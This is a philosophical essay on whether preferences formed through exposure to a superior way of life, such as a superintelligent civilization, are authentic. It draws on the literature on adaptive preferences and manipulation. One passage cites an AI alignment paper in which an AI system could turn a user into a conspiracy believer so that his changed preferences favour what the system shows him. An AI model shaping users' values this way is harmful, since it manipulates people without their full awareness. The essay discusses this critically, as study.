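# Authenticity of preferences changed by exposure to a superior way of life

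## The question and its terms

People who encounter a richer, healthier or more capable society often end up wanting to live as its members do. Philosophers of autonomy ask whether a want that arises this way is really the person's own. The problem becomes more acute if some people keep living under human government next to a superintelligent civilization, whose members think far better than any human does. Some writers on superintelligence have discussed this arrangement.

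One example is a forty-year-old villager in such a community who grows vegetables and teaches at the school. Until last year she expected to grow old where she was born. She can see the nearest town of the other civilization from the hill behind her house, and she has walked around it on open days. People there hardly ever fall ill, work when they feel like it, and can learn anything they are curious about. She now asks to leave. Nobody has threatened her or told her anything false.

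Whether a person's new preference is authentic, or her own, is a question about how the preference relates to her. Whether anyone has interfered with her is a separate question about how somebody else has behaved. The two are easy to confuse because in the cases that come to mind most readily, such as a cult or a con man, the preference is not her own and someone has interfered with her.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, as shown in her words or choices. It is authentic if it counts as her own under some stated account of autonomy. Some philosophers judge this by how a want fits the rest of her present attitudes, others by how she came to have it. Exposure means seeing, visiting or trying another way of life, without force or false statements. Interference is an act by an outside party that wrongs people by changing their options or their wants. Because interference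 is a moral term, the neutral word for anything that changes a preference is influence. Measuring an influence requires a baseline, the course her preferences would have taken without it. The baseline is hard to define in the villager's case because the town is there whether or not it holds open days.

### Four combinations

A nurse spends two summers helping on her cousin's farm and finds that she likes the work. She thinks it over for a winter, then takes on a farm of her own. Her preference for farming is authentic, and nobody has wronged her.

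*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes the opposite case. An imaginary patient is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She regards no treatment as futile, so she insists on an expensive cure for an ailment that does not threaten her life. Her doctor has already decided against it but does not want to upset her. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do, and she turns it down. He has exploited people's known tendency to react differently to a death rate than to the matching survival rate, and has led her to a choice that conflicts with her other values. It is hard to regard the refusal as her own or the doctor as blameless.

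The answers differ in another of Gorin's cases. Jacques believes in God and has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments through, accepts them and kills himself. James did nothing to impair his cousin's thinking. If a preference is one's own when it follows from convictions one has reached by oneself, then Jacques's last preference was his own, but James still wronged him. Jacques's conviction may have been unreasonable, but people have many unreasonable preferences that are clearly their own. Similarly, if the villager's neighbours gave her a scrupulously fair tour because they wanted her land, she might have a complaint against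 them and still be right that her wish to leave is her own.

One real case may be an example of an inauthentic preference with no wrongdoer. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. With his consent, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. His score on the standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened to almost nothing but Johnny Cash, dropping the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and the Dutch songs he had preferred for decades. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites, apparently without noticing.

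Nobody planned the change in his taste, and nobody wronged him. Because the taste came and went with the device's battery, it seems to belong more to the device than to him. But he was delighted with it and called himself "Mr. B. II", an improved version, so someone who gives great weight to what a person endorses afterwards might count the taste as his own. Mantione and colleagues focus on the neuroscience and don't address whether it was.

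### How seeing changes a preference

The villager says she changed her mind because of what she saw. That could describe at least five different processes, and they do not all have the same implications for whether her new preference is authentic.

The villager may simply have learned something. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli describe a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one is the winner, and then prefers it. They call this change derived, because she preferred winning to losing all along. They call a change fundamental when the preference that changes rests on no other preference. If the villager has always preferred a long life to a short one, and discovers that the town can cure the lung disease that killed her father, her new preference is derived from one she already had. This is the easiest kind of change to call hers.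 But learning a fact can also change more than a person's beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone sociable who reads a letter announcing a death and loses all taste for company.

Trying things can also create a taste where there was none. The villager sits in on a mathematics class in the town, at first out of politeness, and after three months she looks forward to it all week. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys research in psychology and economics on how preferences form, and credits the philosopher John Dewey with the idea that people find their goals as they act, rather than settling them all beforehand. It also reports experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. So the villager may enjoy the class partly because she chose to attend it, especially if she had no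 strong view of mathematics to begin with.

Exposure can also change the standard by which she judges her own life. Economists have models in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and Kanwal and Tran note that in some of these the reference point moves with expectations. To use invented numbers, if her house offers comfort worth 10 and she expects 10, she feels neither gain nor loss. After a few visits to a town where comfort is worth 50, she comes to expect 30, and she now feels a loss of 20 in the same house, though she has learned nothing new about it. If the town disappeared, a woman who had only gained information might be content again, while a woman whose standard had shifted would stay dissatisfied with her house, at least for a while.

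Her preference may also have stayed the same while the village got worse. Each departure takes something from the village, such as a pupil from the school, a singer from the choir or, eventually, the only midwife. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, one will leave whatever the others do, another will leave once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who will leave only after the other 99. Everybody ends up leaving, although 99 of them preferred the full village to the town. If the villager who would have followed the first departure instead waits for two, one person leaves and the other 99 stay. People in the two cases have almost the same preferences, so the number of departures is poor evidence of what people want. Those who left the emptying village did not necessarily do wrong, since each had a right to go.

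Finally, trying a new way of life can create dependence, which makes returning to the old one difficult or impossible. The villager starts a treatment in the town that she has to renew every month, and while she is away her seed stock dies and she forgets how to do half of what she used to do by hand. When someone asks whether she wants to stay in the town, she says yes and means it, but partly because leaving would be so hard. She might also overrate the town because of what she gave up for it. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran collect, people who have invested in a course of action tend to persist in it even when stopping would serve them better. It is therefore better to ask her whether she would make the same choice again if she could return without difficulty or loss than to ask whether she is satisfied.

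In any of these processes, an outside party may select what she sees. A guide can show her the hospital and leave out the people who moved to the town and regret it. The village council can schedule school trips for days when the town is at its worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this worry about even the mildest "nudges" (subtle, non-coercive pushes toward a choice). Someone who offers only accurate information might still manipulate by choosing which information to offer. Its example is nutrition labels, which may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste.

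### Two answers that are too easy

Influence can be wrong even when it involves no force and no lies, as in the case of the ninety-year-old patient, whose doctor used neither. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A rule against only force and lies is clear, and an observer can often check whether people have kept to it, but it misses this kind of manipulation.

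A guide has to begin the tour on some street, but that does not excuse picking the street for its effect on the villager's judgment. Defenders of the rule reply that the doctor also has to state the figure one way or the other, and that it cannot be wrong to pick an option when some choice is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man on his way to a job interview who uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The rule also does not settle cases of dependence. A neighbour who hands out a treatment that nobody can safely stop, and who says so openly, has neither lied nor forced anyone, but it is still unclear whether he has done wrong.

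"Any caused change is interference" is too broad. By that definition, every school and most friendships interfere with people's preferences. It also leaves nothing to protect, because no villager has ever had uncaused wants. Kanwal and Tran gather evidence that preferences shift with age, hunger, tools, company and even the wording of a researcher's question. Under a narrower version, all influence except rational argument would be interference, a conclusion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls too radical for most people to accept. That version would make it suspect to appeal to the Golden Rule, show someone a graphic picture of what smoking does, or wear a clean shirt to a job interview.

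Blocking a change is also a way of shaping people. If the village council built a wall to hide the town, it would be deciding what the villager gets to want. *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on the ethics of AI, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hold back legitimate ones. Both duties seem to apply to a council too.

One might try to draw the line by comparing what a person wanted before the change with what she wants after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this idea in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their toy example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now wants never to see them, but once they have turned him into a believer, he always wants to see them. They call this normative ambiguity, because no course of action is best by both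 of his rankings. They then compared eight standards for deciding which ranking should count, including the person's initial ranking and whatever ranking he holds at each moment. Each standard either encouraged influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious as to be impractical, often allowing the system only to do nothing.

They also noticed that the influence in Bob's case may look welcome if the story is changed and the mathematics kept the same. The villager's case has the same structure. She should stay by last year's ranking and go by this year's, whether a slanted tour misled her or she learned to read. The two rankings therefore cannot settle the matter, and one has to look at how she got from one to the other. There is no agreed test for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding,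 from honest and rational persuasion, and adds that researchers disagree about where harmful manipulation ends and legitimate influence begins.

### What "superior" means

A superior way of life, in this report, is one that offers more of what most people value, such as health, ease, knowledge and choice. The definition is modest because the word "superior" can suggest that, if life in the town is better, it doesn't matter how the villager came to want it. "Most people" has to include the villagers as they were before contact. Otherwise any way of life that won converts and kept them happy would count as superior, and the fact that people had converted would be enough to justify converting them.

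A way of life can be superior in this sense but worse for a particular person. The village midwife has delivered half of her neighbours, and she cares most about being needed. In the town, births carry no risk and nobody would need her. She would be healthier there, with more to do and more to learn, but she might still be right to stay. But her staying proves no more than the other woman's leaving, because people sometimes want little when little is within their reach. Philosophers call a want that has shrunk in this way an adaptive preference.

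## Workers after the Industrial Revolution and adaptive preferences

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. The fable doesn't quite fit the idea, because the fox forms a false belief about the grapes. As Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition, the fox might instead have simply stopped wanting them. His desire would then have adapted to what he could get, leaving him with no false belief and no frustrated desire.

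Elster aimed this at utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If a farmer fences off the vines, the fox loses nothing by that standard, because he no longer wants grapes. In *Sour grapes*, the book's title chapter, Elster answers that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them. The farmer can't defend the fence by citing indifference that the fence caused. A village council's reasoning would be circular in the same way if it barred everyone from going to the town and later defended the ban by citing how few people asked to go.

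Holton separates two failures of the standard. First, if people adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so the standard could not recommend one over another. Second, the standard leaves out the fox's loss, since he would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

### Better off in 1750 or in 1850?

Elster's historical case is the Industrial Revolution. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, presents it as a comparison of three societies: the preindustrial one, the industrial one that followed, and a fairer industrial one that never came about. By 1850 people could imagine the fairer society, and they thought less of their own by comparison. Their wants may have risen faster than their means.

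In an invented example, a weaver in 1750 wants three things and has all three, while his great-grandson in 1850 wants ten and has six. Elster thinks this change may still be an improvement, even though unmet wants have risen from zero to four, because a frustrated want is evidence of autonomy. Someone who wants what he cannot have has evidently not reduced his wants to match what he can get.

A reviewer of *Explaining Technical Change* and *Sour Grapes*, which Elster published in the same year, asks in the London Review of Books why one should count unmet wants at all. If one counts satisfied wants, the great-grandson is ahead by six to three, without any mention of autonomy. This also partly deals with the fox, who would score higher if he wanted the grapes and got them. But a government could easily inflate the score by getting people to want many things that are cheap to supply.

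The reviewer also doubts that people's preferences can be used to compare life at the two dates. Elster observes that majorities in 1750 and 1850 might each prefer life in their own time, which would not settle which was better. But hardly anyone was alive in both years. A man of 1850, asked whether he would rather be some Joe Higgins of 1750, could reply that Higgins's life looks hard but would probably have seemed all right to someone who grew up in it. Mongin adds that people in 1750 would have needed a premonition of industrial society to rank it.

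The villager avoids both problems because she is one person and has walked around the town. But like Bob with his conspiracy theories, she still has no neutral position from which to compare the two lives.

Elster did propose some formal tests of autonomy, and Mongin shows that two of them conflict in this case. Under the first, we may presume that a person is autonomous if what he would like best is out of his reach. The worker of 1850 who longs for a fairer society passes. Under the second, which Elster put forward only tentatively, a change in what is available should not reverse a strict preference. If people preferred preindustrial life before the change and industrial life after it, they fail. The villager fails too, assuming that the town has only recently begun to admit people. That seems too harsh, since she may have reversed her ranking only because she learned that the town can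 cure her lungs.

### Adapting, craving, planning and learning

An adaptive preference shifts toward what a person can get, without her intending it. Elster thinks such changes have recognisable signs. The person comes to think less of the unavailable option rather than more of the available one, the change tends to overshoot, and it reverses quickly when her circumstances do. One can therefore test for adaptation by making the option available. If the fox stops thinking the grapes are sour once he can reach them, his indifference to them was adaptive.

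Unlike an adaptive preference, a counteradaptive preference shifts toward what is out of reach. Elster's example is a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London and in London when he is in Paris. Mongin objects that the man can take the boat whenever he likes, so his wants depend on where he is and not on what is possible. A better example is a person who finds the grass greener on the other side of a fence, which can be tested by removing the fence and seeing whether the person still finds that grass greener.

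Character planning is the deliberate reshaping of one's own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists have practised it. The planner wants to have certain desires, and Elster expects this to make an observable difference. She will tend to think better of what she has, whereas someone who merely adapts will think worse of what she lacks. He also expects that the planner won't change her desires more than her situation requires.

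These signs can be hard to use. Suppose the villager rates the town two points above the village. She can close the gap by raising her rating of the village two points or lowering her rating of the town by the same amount. Standard utility theory has no absolute zero and represents only the gap, so, as Mongin points out, we cannot use it to tell the two changes apart. Mongin also objects that Elster never tests the claim about overshooting, and that many real changes are partly planned and partly outside the person's control. A soldier who asks for a posting to the front in the hope of becoming brave has planned a change in his character, but the gunfire then changes him in ways he does not control.

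Learning, unlike adaptation, is hard to undo. If the villager wants the town because she found out about the cure, she will still want it after the gate closes. But habits are also hard to undo. Mongin gives the example of a farmer who once worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the countryside. He may know something his city friends do not, or he may be attached to country life out of habit. We cannot tell which by waiting to see whether his preference fades. It would help more to ask what he found out by living in both places, and whether someone with the same information but not the habit would find it persuasive.

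### Testing both preferences

People who think that the villager's new preference is genuine often say that her old contentment was adapted. This is harder to show than it may seem. David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she has too little talent to compose great music and becomes a philosopher. Her ranking has not changed, since she always preferred philosophy to law. Her preference becomes adaptive, in Enoch's sense, only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. It is also not adaptive if she gives up music because she learns that she would lose all her friends by pursuing it, since that is a fact about how good the option is.

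So whether the villager's contentment was adaptive depends on what she thought last year. If she would always have gone to the town had she been allowed in, opening the gate changed her options but not her preference. If she ranked the village higher only because going meant never seeing her parents again, she was weighing that loss. Her contentment was adaptive only if she thought the village better than the town, apart from what she would lose by moving, and thought so because the town was closed to her.

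Her new longing needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the town admits ten villagers a year, and she first wants to go in the week it announces the quota. She might want to move because places are scarce and other people want them. The town could test this by giving her a permanent right to move. Her longing was counteradaptive if she loses interest once she can go whenever she likes, but probably not if she goes ahead with the move.

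The new preference might also be adaptive, a possibility its defenders tend to overlook. People adapt to whatever is available, so access to something can create a taste for it, just as lack of access can destroy one. The reviewer in the London Review of Books gives the typical example of a person in 1850 who had more taste for knick-knacks and less for poaching than his predecessor in 1750. Showing that the villager's old contentment was adapted therefore does nothing to vindicate her new want, which may be an adaptation too.

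### What is wrong with adapting

The same reviewer asks why anybody should object to adaptation. Most people come to like what they can get and lose their taste for what they can't. Elster objects that this happens without their awareness, but he concedes that every desire has causes. The reviewer asks why adaptation should be called irrational and not just lucky. The fox was at fault for deceiving himself about the grapes, but most adaptation involves no self-deception.

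Enoch answers that a good reason to prefer something concerns the thing preferred. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, the money is a reason to have the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, if a lifelong longing to compose would make the teenager miserable, that is a reason to be rid of the longing, but it does not make composing any less worthwhile. Adaptive preferences often rest on this wrong kind of reason, so there is something irrational about them. Enoch adds that they may still be sensible on the whole, and that their irrationality does not show that they are any less a person's own.

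Hugh Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, goes further and defends one form of adaptation. He follows the Stoics and Epicureans, who held that a desire one cannot fulfil is an obstacle to happiness. Such a desire causes worry, longing and disappointment, and it competes with desires one could fulfil. Dropping it need not mean giving up on what is good. Children who wish they could fly, for example, are better off for getting over it. Breakey contrasts dropping a desire with the fox's false belief, and with the habit of disparaging something one still wants deep down. He also distinguishes it from resignation, in which people still have a desire but no longer treat it as a reason for anyone to act.

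Elster made an exception for deliberate Stoic training, but Breakey thinks the exception is too narrow. People who burn an old lover's photographs, or tell themselves to make the best of it, are also shaping their own ends, if less methodically. That seems right, though a deliberate adaptation is not always benign. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which a person knowingly stamps out her desires because she has so few options left. A prisoner who trains himself not to want visitors has planned his character, but one can still think that imprisonment caused the change in what he wants.

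Breakey's advice is as good for the villager after she moves as it was before. If she can't go back, she would be wise to stop missing the choir. But her contentment in the town will then show that she has followed good advice, so it will be weaker evidence that she chose well.

### Influence that is hidden and influence that is not

Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster failed to explain why. Colburn's explanation is that the influence is covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference and so cannot have decided on it for herself. Character planning, such as training oneself out of ambition, can add to autonomy because the person knows what he is doing.

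The word "necessarily" matters because hardly anyone knows where all her tastes came from, and if mere ignorance were enough, most tastes would fail. The natural reading is that a necessarily covert influence would stop working if the person noticed it. If someone tells the fox that he thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, and he believes it, he has no reason left to think them sour. One could do the same with the villager by telling her everything known about how she came to want the town, including who chose the route of her tour and why, and then asking her again whether she wants it.

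Much of what happens to her would not count as covert influence. She can know that a few visits to the town have raised her idea of a comfortable house, and still find her own house cold. She can start the monthly treatment after reading a full account of how hard it is to stop. Yet she might reasonably complain about either influence. Colburn's view allows for this, because he treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

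He also allows covert means if the decision to use them was open. A man who has failed to change himself by ordinary effort might ask an expert in hidden persuasion to change him. If the villager hired such an expert to help her settle in the town, her new fondness for the place could still be her own, but the same technique would count against its being her own if the town supplied the expert without telling her.

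The hardest case for Colburn's explanation is an influence that is both open and terrible. Enoch describes a young woman in a very conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to live that way. Nobody has hidden anything from her, and she may be able to explain exactly how she was brought up to want it, so if something is wrong with her preference, the problem is probably not concealment.

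### When exposure looks like correction

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum brought women in her position into the debate. Both hold that one should judge people's lives by their capabilities, or what they are able to do and be, not only by how satisfied they are. The textbook chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts) calls adaptation a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of wellbeing. People who have very little may learn to be pleased with small things, and a satisfaction survey will then make their poverty look mild.

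In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum writes about two Indian women, Vasanti and Jayamma. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She came to think of herself as someone with rights that he had violated only after she had left him and encountered a women's organisation. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men and never promoted them. She did not protest, because she saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum also describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not think of their situation as unhealthy. After a government programme gave them information and got them talking to each other, they became far more discontented and began to make demands of local officials.

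When the women learned that other arrangements were possible, they became less satisfied. Most people would say that they now saw their situation more accurately, so it seems perverse to worry in this case that exposure tampered with their preferences.

It is less clear that their preferences changed. Vasanti never liked being beaten, and Jayamma would presumably have taken equal pay if the kiln had offered it. They did not think anyone owed them something better, so their earlier state resembles Breakey's resignation more than the fox's change in preference. When exposure to a better life ends such resignation, the want that emerges is one they already had. It is therefore easy to call the want their own, but their cases are a poor guide to someone who really was happy with her earlier life.

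#### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch thinks the problem with the hungry woman's preference is how she came to have it. The preference need not conflict with her other attitudes. She may approve of it without reservation, which he thinks only shows how deep the oppression goes. Its content cannot be the problem either, because a woman under no such pressure might go hungry for her husband out of love. Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice toward the person shaped it in the right sort of way. This does not count against the fox's indifference to the grapes, because nobody wronged him. His indifference would be less than fully autonomous if he had been entitled to the grapes and Aesop had put them out of reach for the sake of a story.

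Enoch admits that the phrase "in the right sort of way" is vague. He imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with a piano, where he grows to love playing. He still loves it after his release. The kidnapping caused his love of music, but the injustice of the kidnapping played no part, so the preference seems his own. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous when the injustice is graver or plays a larger part in causing it. A person can later make a preference shaped by injustice her own, perhaps by endorsing it with a full understanding of where it came from.

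The proposal also applies to changes for the better. Enoch thinks that if someone uses unjust means to move a person from a bad preference to a good one, the good preference is still not fully autonomous. So the superiority of a way of life doesn't justify converting people to it by whatever means work.

Enoch's test is often of little help when a villager's earlier life was decent. On his account, hardship without injustice leaves autonomy intact unless the person is at odds with her own desires. If the village was merely poorer than the town, and nobody had wronged her by keeping her there, her old contentment was her own. If nobody wronged her during her visits, her new preference is her own too. That may well be right, but it does not settle which of the two she should act on.

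The result is more interesting if the town has wronged her. Suppose it could send its lung treatment to the village at no cost, that the villagers have a right to it, and that the town refuses in order to get them to move. She prefers the town with the treatment to the village without it. That is a sensible choice between the options she has, and Enoch would not call it adaptive, although the town has wronged her by narrowing them. If, after some months of this, she comes to despise village life altogether, injustice has begun to shape what she wants. (Rosa Terlazzo, whose lead Enoch follows in judging the process by moral standards, looks instead at how good the options were when the preference formed.)

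#### Whose choices get dismissed

Any theory that calls some preferences defective will attract people who want to overrule them. Serene Khader warns against this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), because outsiders are quick to assume that poor women who accept bad terms cannot think for themselves, when many of them are bargaining shrewdly with very little. A woman may eat last in return for security or her children's goodwill. Enoch accepts the point about bargaining, and says that taking away the best of someone's bad options without improving the others adds insult to injury. He also distinguishes two kinds of autonomy: living by commitments that are truly one's own, and having the last word on one's own affairs, which he calls sovereignty. The hungry woman may lack the first kind and still have a claim to sovereignty.

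Khader still criticizes some preferences as inappropriately adaptive, but only those that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions hostile to it, and that they could be expected to give up under better conditions. Exposure is therefore part of her test, since one way to identify such a preference is to improve a person's circumstances and see what she then wants.

That test does not apply to a decent life. The villager had enough to eat, work that she liked and neighbours who respected her. Her wish to stay was compatible with basic flourishing, so losing it when she saw the town does not show that anything was wrong with it. A missionary from the town who cited Vasanti as a precedent would be applying an argument about violence to people who merely have less.

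#### Whether adaptation explains anything

Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that adaptation does not explain what is wrong with a preference. If satisfying an adaptive preference does a person no good, some other feature of the preference must explain why, and any preference with that feature would be just as bad, however it arose. The examples in this debate give him a good deal of support. Getting over the wish to fly is adaptive and harmless, and a false belief picked up from a bad book can ruin a choice as thoroughly as the fox's can. If Dorsey is right, the villager should ask whether she was wrong about anything and which life would be better for her, and she need not work out whether her old contentment was adapted.

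I think that he is right about what makes a preference bad, but that adaptation still matters as evidence.

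## A philosopher whose values are replaced overnight

Dorsey's argument concerns whether a preference is good or bad for the person who has it. A preference could be good for her and still not be her own. A case from the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), retold in Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, illustrates this. Ann and Beth are academic philosophers. Ann gladly works very long hours and has few interests outside philosophy. Beth wants a rounded life, so she limits her working hours. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has specialists secretly alter Beth's brain, and she wakes up with Ann's values in place of her own. She drops her hobbies, works as hard as Ann, and is happy about it.

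The dean has obviously wronged Beth. It is harder to say whether her new devotion to philosophy is her own, because she and Ann are now what Mele calls psychological twins. They have the same values and would defend them in the same way. If Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't, something outside their present minds must make the difference.

### Tests that look only at the present

On Harry Frankfurt's well-known account, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on her present attitudes. Sider sets out the account's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as stay at one's desk until midnight. If that desire produces the action, it is the person's will. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. A researcher who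 wants to know what a craving feels like, but does not want to act on it, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Frankfurt uses two drug addicts to show why volitions matter. Neither can resist the drug, but one hates his craving and wants not to act on it, while the other is glad to have it. Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that, for Frankfurt, the willing addict has made the craving his own by endorsing it, while the unwilling addict may be acting on a desire that is alien to him.

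The person must also be satisfied with her higher-order desire. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains being satisfied with a desire as having no aversion to it at a still higher order. Beth says that she wants her devotion to philosophy to be what moves her and that she is content to want this, so her devotion counts as hers.

Frankfurt accepts results of this kind. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" so far as responsibility goes. Frankfurt does require the desire to fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. If Beth woke up devoted to her work but still distraught over every missed swim, her devotion might not count as hers. This has the odd consequence that Beth has a stronger claim to her new values the more thoroughly the specialists replace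 her old ones.

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also starts from the person's present attitudes. He thinks she is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and assimilates them to herself. Beth identifies with her devotion, so she passes this part of the test. But Dworkin also requires the process of identification to meet certain procedural constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, in his early work he denies that a person is autonomous if her identification reflects certain kinds of decisive influence by others. The dean's influence was decisive, so Beth fails the full test.

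It is less clear which other influences would count. Ann's thesis supervisor may have been decisive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) criticizes accounts that simply stipulate which influences interfere with a person's thinking for not explaining why those influences threaten self-government and others do not.

A different problem for Frankfurt's account is explaining where higher-order desires get their authority. If a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order desire, the second-order desire seems to need the backing of a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats his approach and the procedural one, which it attributes to Dworkin among others, as two responses to this regress. Frankfurt's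 reply does not help with Beth, since the specialists could have installed the decisive commitment too.

Talbert still thinks that one should ignore history when judging blame. He discusses another of Mele's cases, in which manipulation turns a woman, also called Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because she acted from ill will and her victim need not know where it came from.

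That seems plausible, but blaming someone for an action is not the same as deciding that the value behind it is her own. Suppose Beth the philosopher misses an old friend's wedding to finish a paper. The friend may resent this and also think, once she learns about the dean, that the ambition is not really Beth's. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* suggests that a reversal like Beth's might reduce a person's blameworthiness without removing it.

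### Tests that look at how she changed

In John Christman's original account, as Weimer describes it in *Beyond History* (2009), a desire is a person's own if she approved of how it developed, or would have approved, and if her approval did not come from a lack of rationality or self-awareness. The old Beth liked her life and would presumably have disapproved of secret brain surgery to change it, so by this test her new devotion is not her own.

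On Christman's later view, a desire is a person's own only if she would not feel alienated from it when she reflects now on the desire and how it arose. Killmister's example is a desire for cheesecake that a hypnotist has implanted. The desire is not autonomous if learning about the hypnotist would make it feel foreign.

Suppose a colleague tells Beth what the specialists did to her. If she is horrified, her devotion fails the test. But she may instead say that the dean did her a favour, because she would otherwise have wasted her evenings at the pool. Weimer objects that Beth's present values determine her answer, and the dean chose those values. The test could even give the wrong result for both twins. If Ann learned that she works so hard because her father praised her only for good marks, she might feel alienated from her devotion while Beth stayed delighted with hers.

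Killmister thinks critics dismiss this test too quickly. Someone who is only partly indoctrinated can examine the new norms from the standpoint of her other values, and if she reconciles the two, the norms have plausibly become hers. If someone is fully indoctrinated, a critic who still denies that the values are hers has to believe in a true self that existed before any social influence. This reply works well for someone who grew up with her values. It works less well for Beth, because the self that the dean displaced existed the day before, with friends, a job and a swimming club, and was neither hidden nor pre-social.

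Christman also requires that nothing has inhibited the person's reflection. His examples include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and a lack of minimal education, and he mentions manipulation without explaining what counts as manipulation. Weimer points out that a mind-controller need not remove anyone's capacity to reflect. Beth can still reason about her values, but she will mostly use the new ones to judge everything else. (Colburn's objection to covert influence may not cover her either, if her new values would survive her finding out.)

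Mele's test does not depend on what Beth thinks of the operation. It asks whether the value bypassed her capacity to control her mental life, which includes her ability to assess and revise her values. As Killmister sets it out, a value is not the person's own if all of the following hold:

1. An outside force gave her the value, and she did not acquire it through her own critical reflection and judgment.
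2. She cannot get rid of the value or weaken it, short of some radical change in circumstances.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has no other values, now or from earlier in her life, that would support her endorsing this one, unless those values also arose through this kind of bypassing.

Beth probably meets all of these, but her history could make a difference. If she had spent years wishing she could work harder, she would already have had a value that supports the new one. Her devotion might then be her own, although the dean would still have wronged her. The operation would also not count against her under Mele's test if she had hired the specialists herself, much as Odysseus arranged for his crew to hold him back when the ship passed the Sirens.

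A value can pass the test without having a good history. Mele imagines a woman called Athena who is magically created as an adult, with a full set of values and the power to shed any of them. He argues that she could possess those values autonomously from the start, although she has no history.

A desire can also have a good history and still not be autonomous. Another of Mele's characters, Alice, studies addiction and decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience it directly. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of her desire for heroin. Although she developed the desire autonomously, she does not keep it autonomously. Mele once proposed that a person autonomously keeps a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that she should. He left this condition out of his full theory, but Weimer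 argues for a revised version. Such a condition matters for the villager's monthly treatment. She may have started it freely, but if she later judges that she should give it up and cannot stop wanting it, her original decision does not make the want fully her own.

### Her standing among other people

In relational accounts, a person's autonomy depends on her position among other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a demanding version that requires substantive independence, meaning that other people must not constrain her when she forms her desires and plans. One could test for this by asking who has power over her and whether they could use it to control what she wants. Beth fails this test because her dean can have her mind rewritten. Ann works for the same dean, so her devotion may fail too.

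Critics often object that this version rules out some ways of life in advance. After careful thought, a woman may freely enter a convent where she must obey her superiors. If her obedience alone means she lacks autonomy, the account seems to reserve autonomy for lives its supporters approve of.

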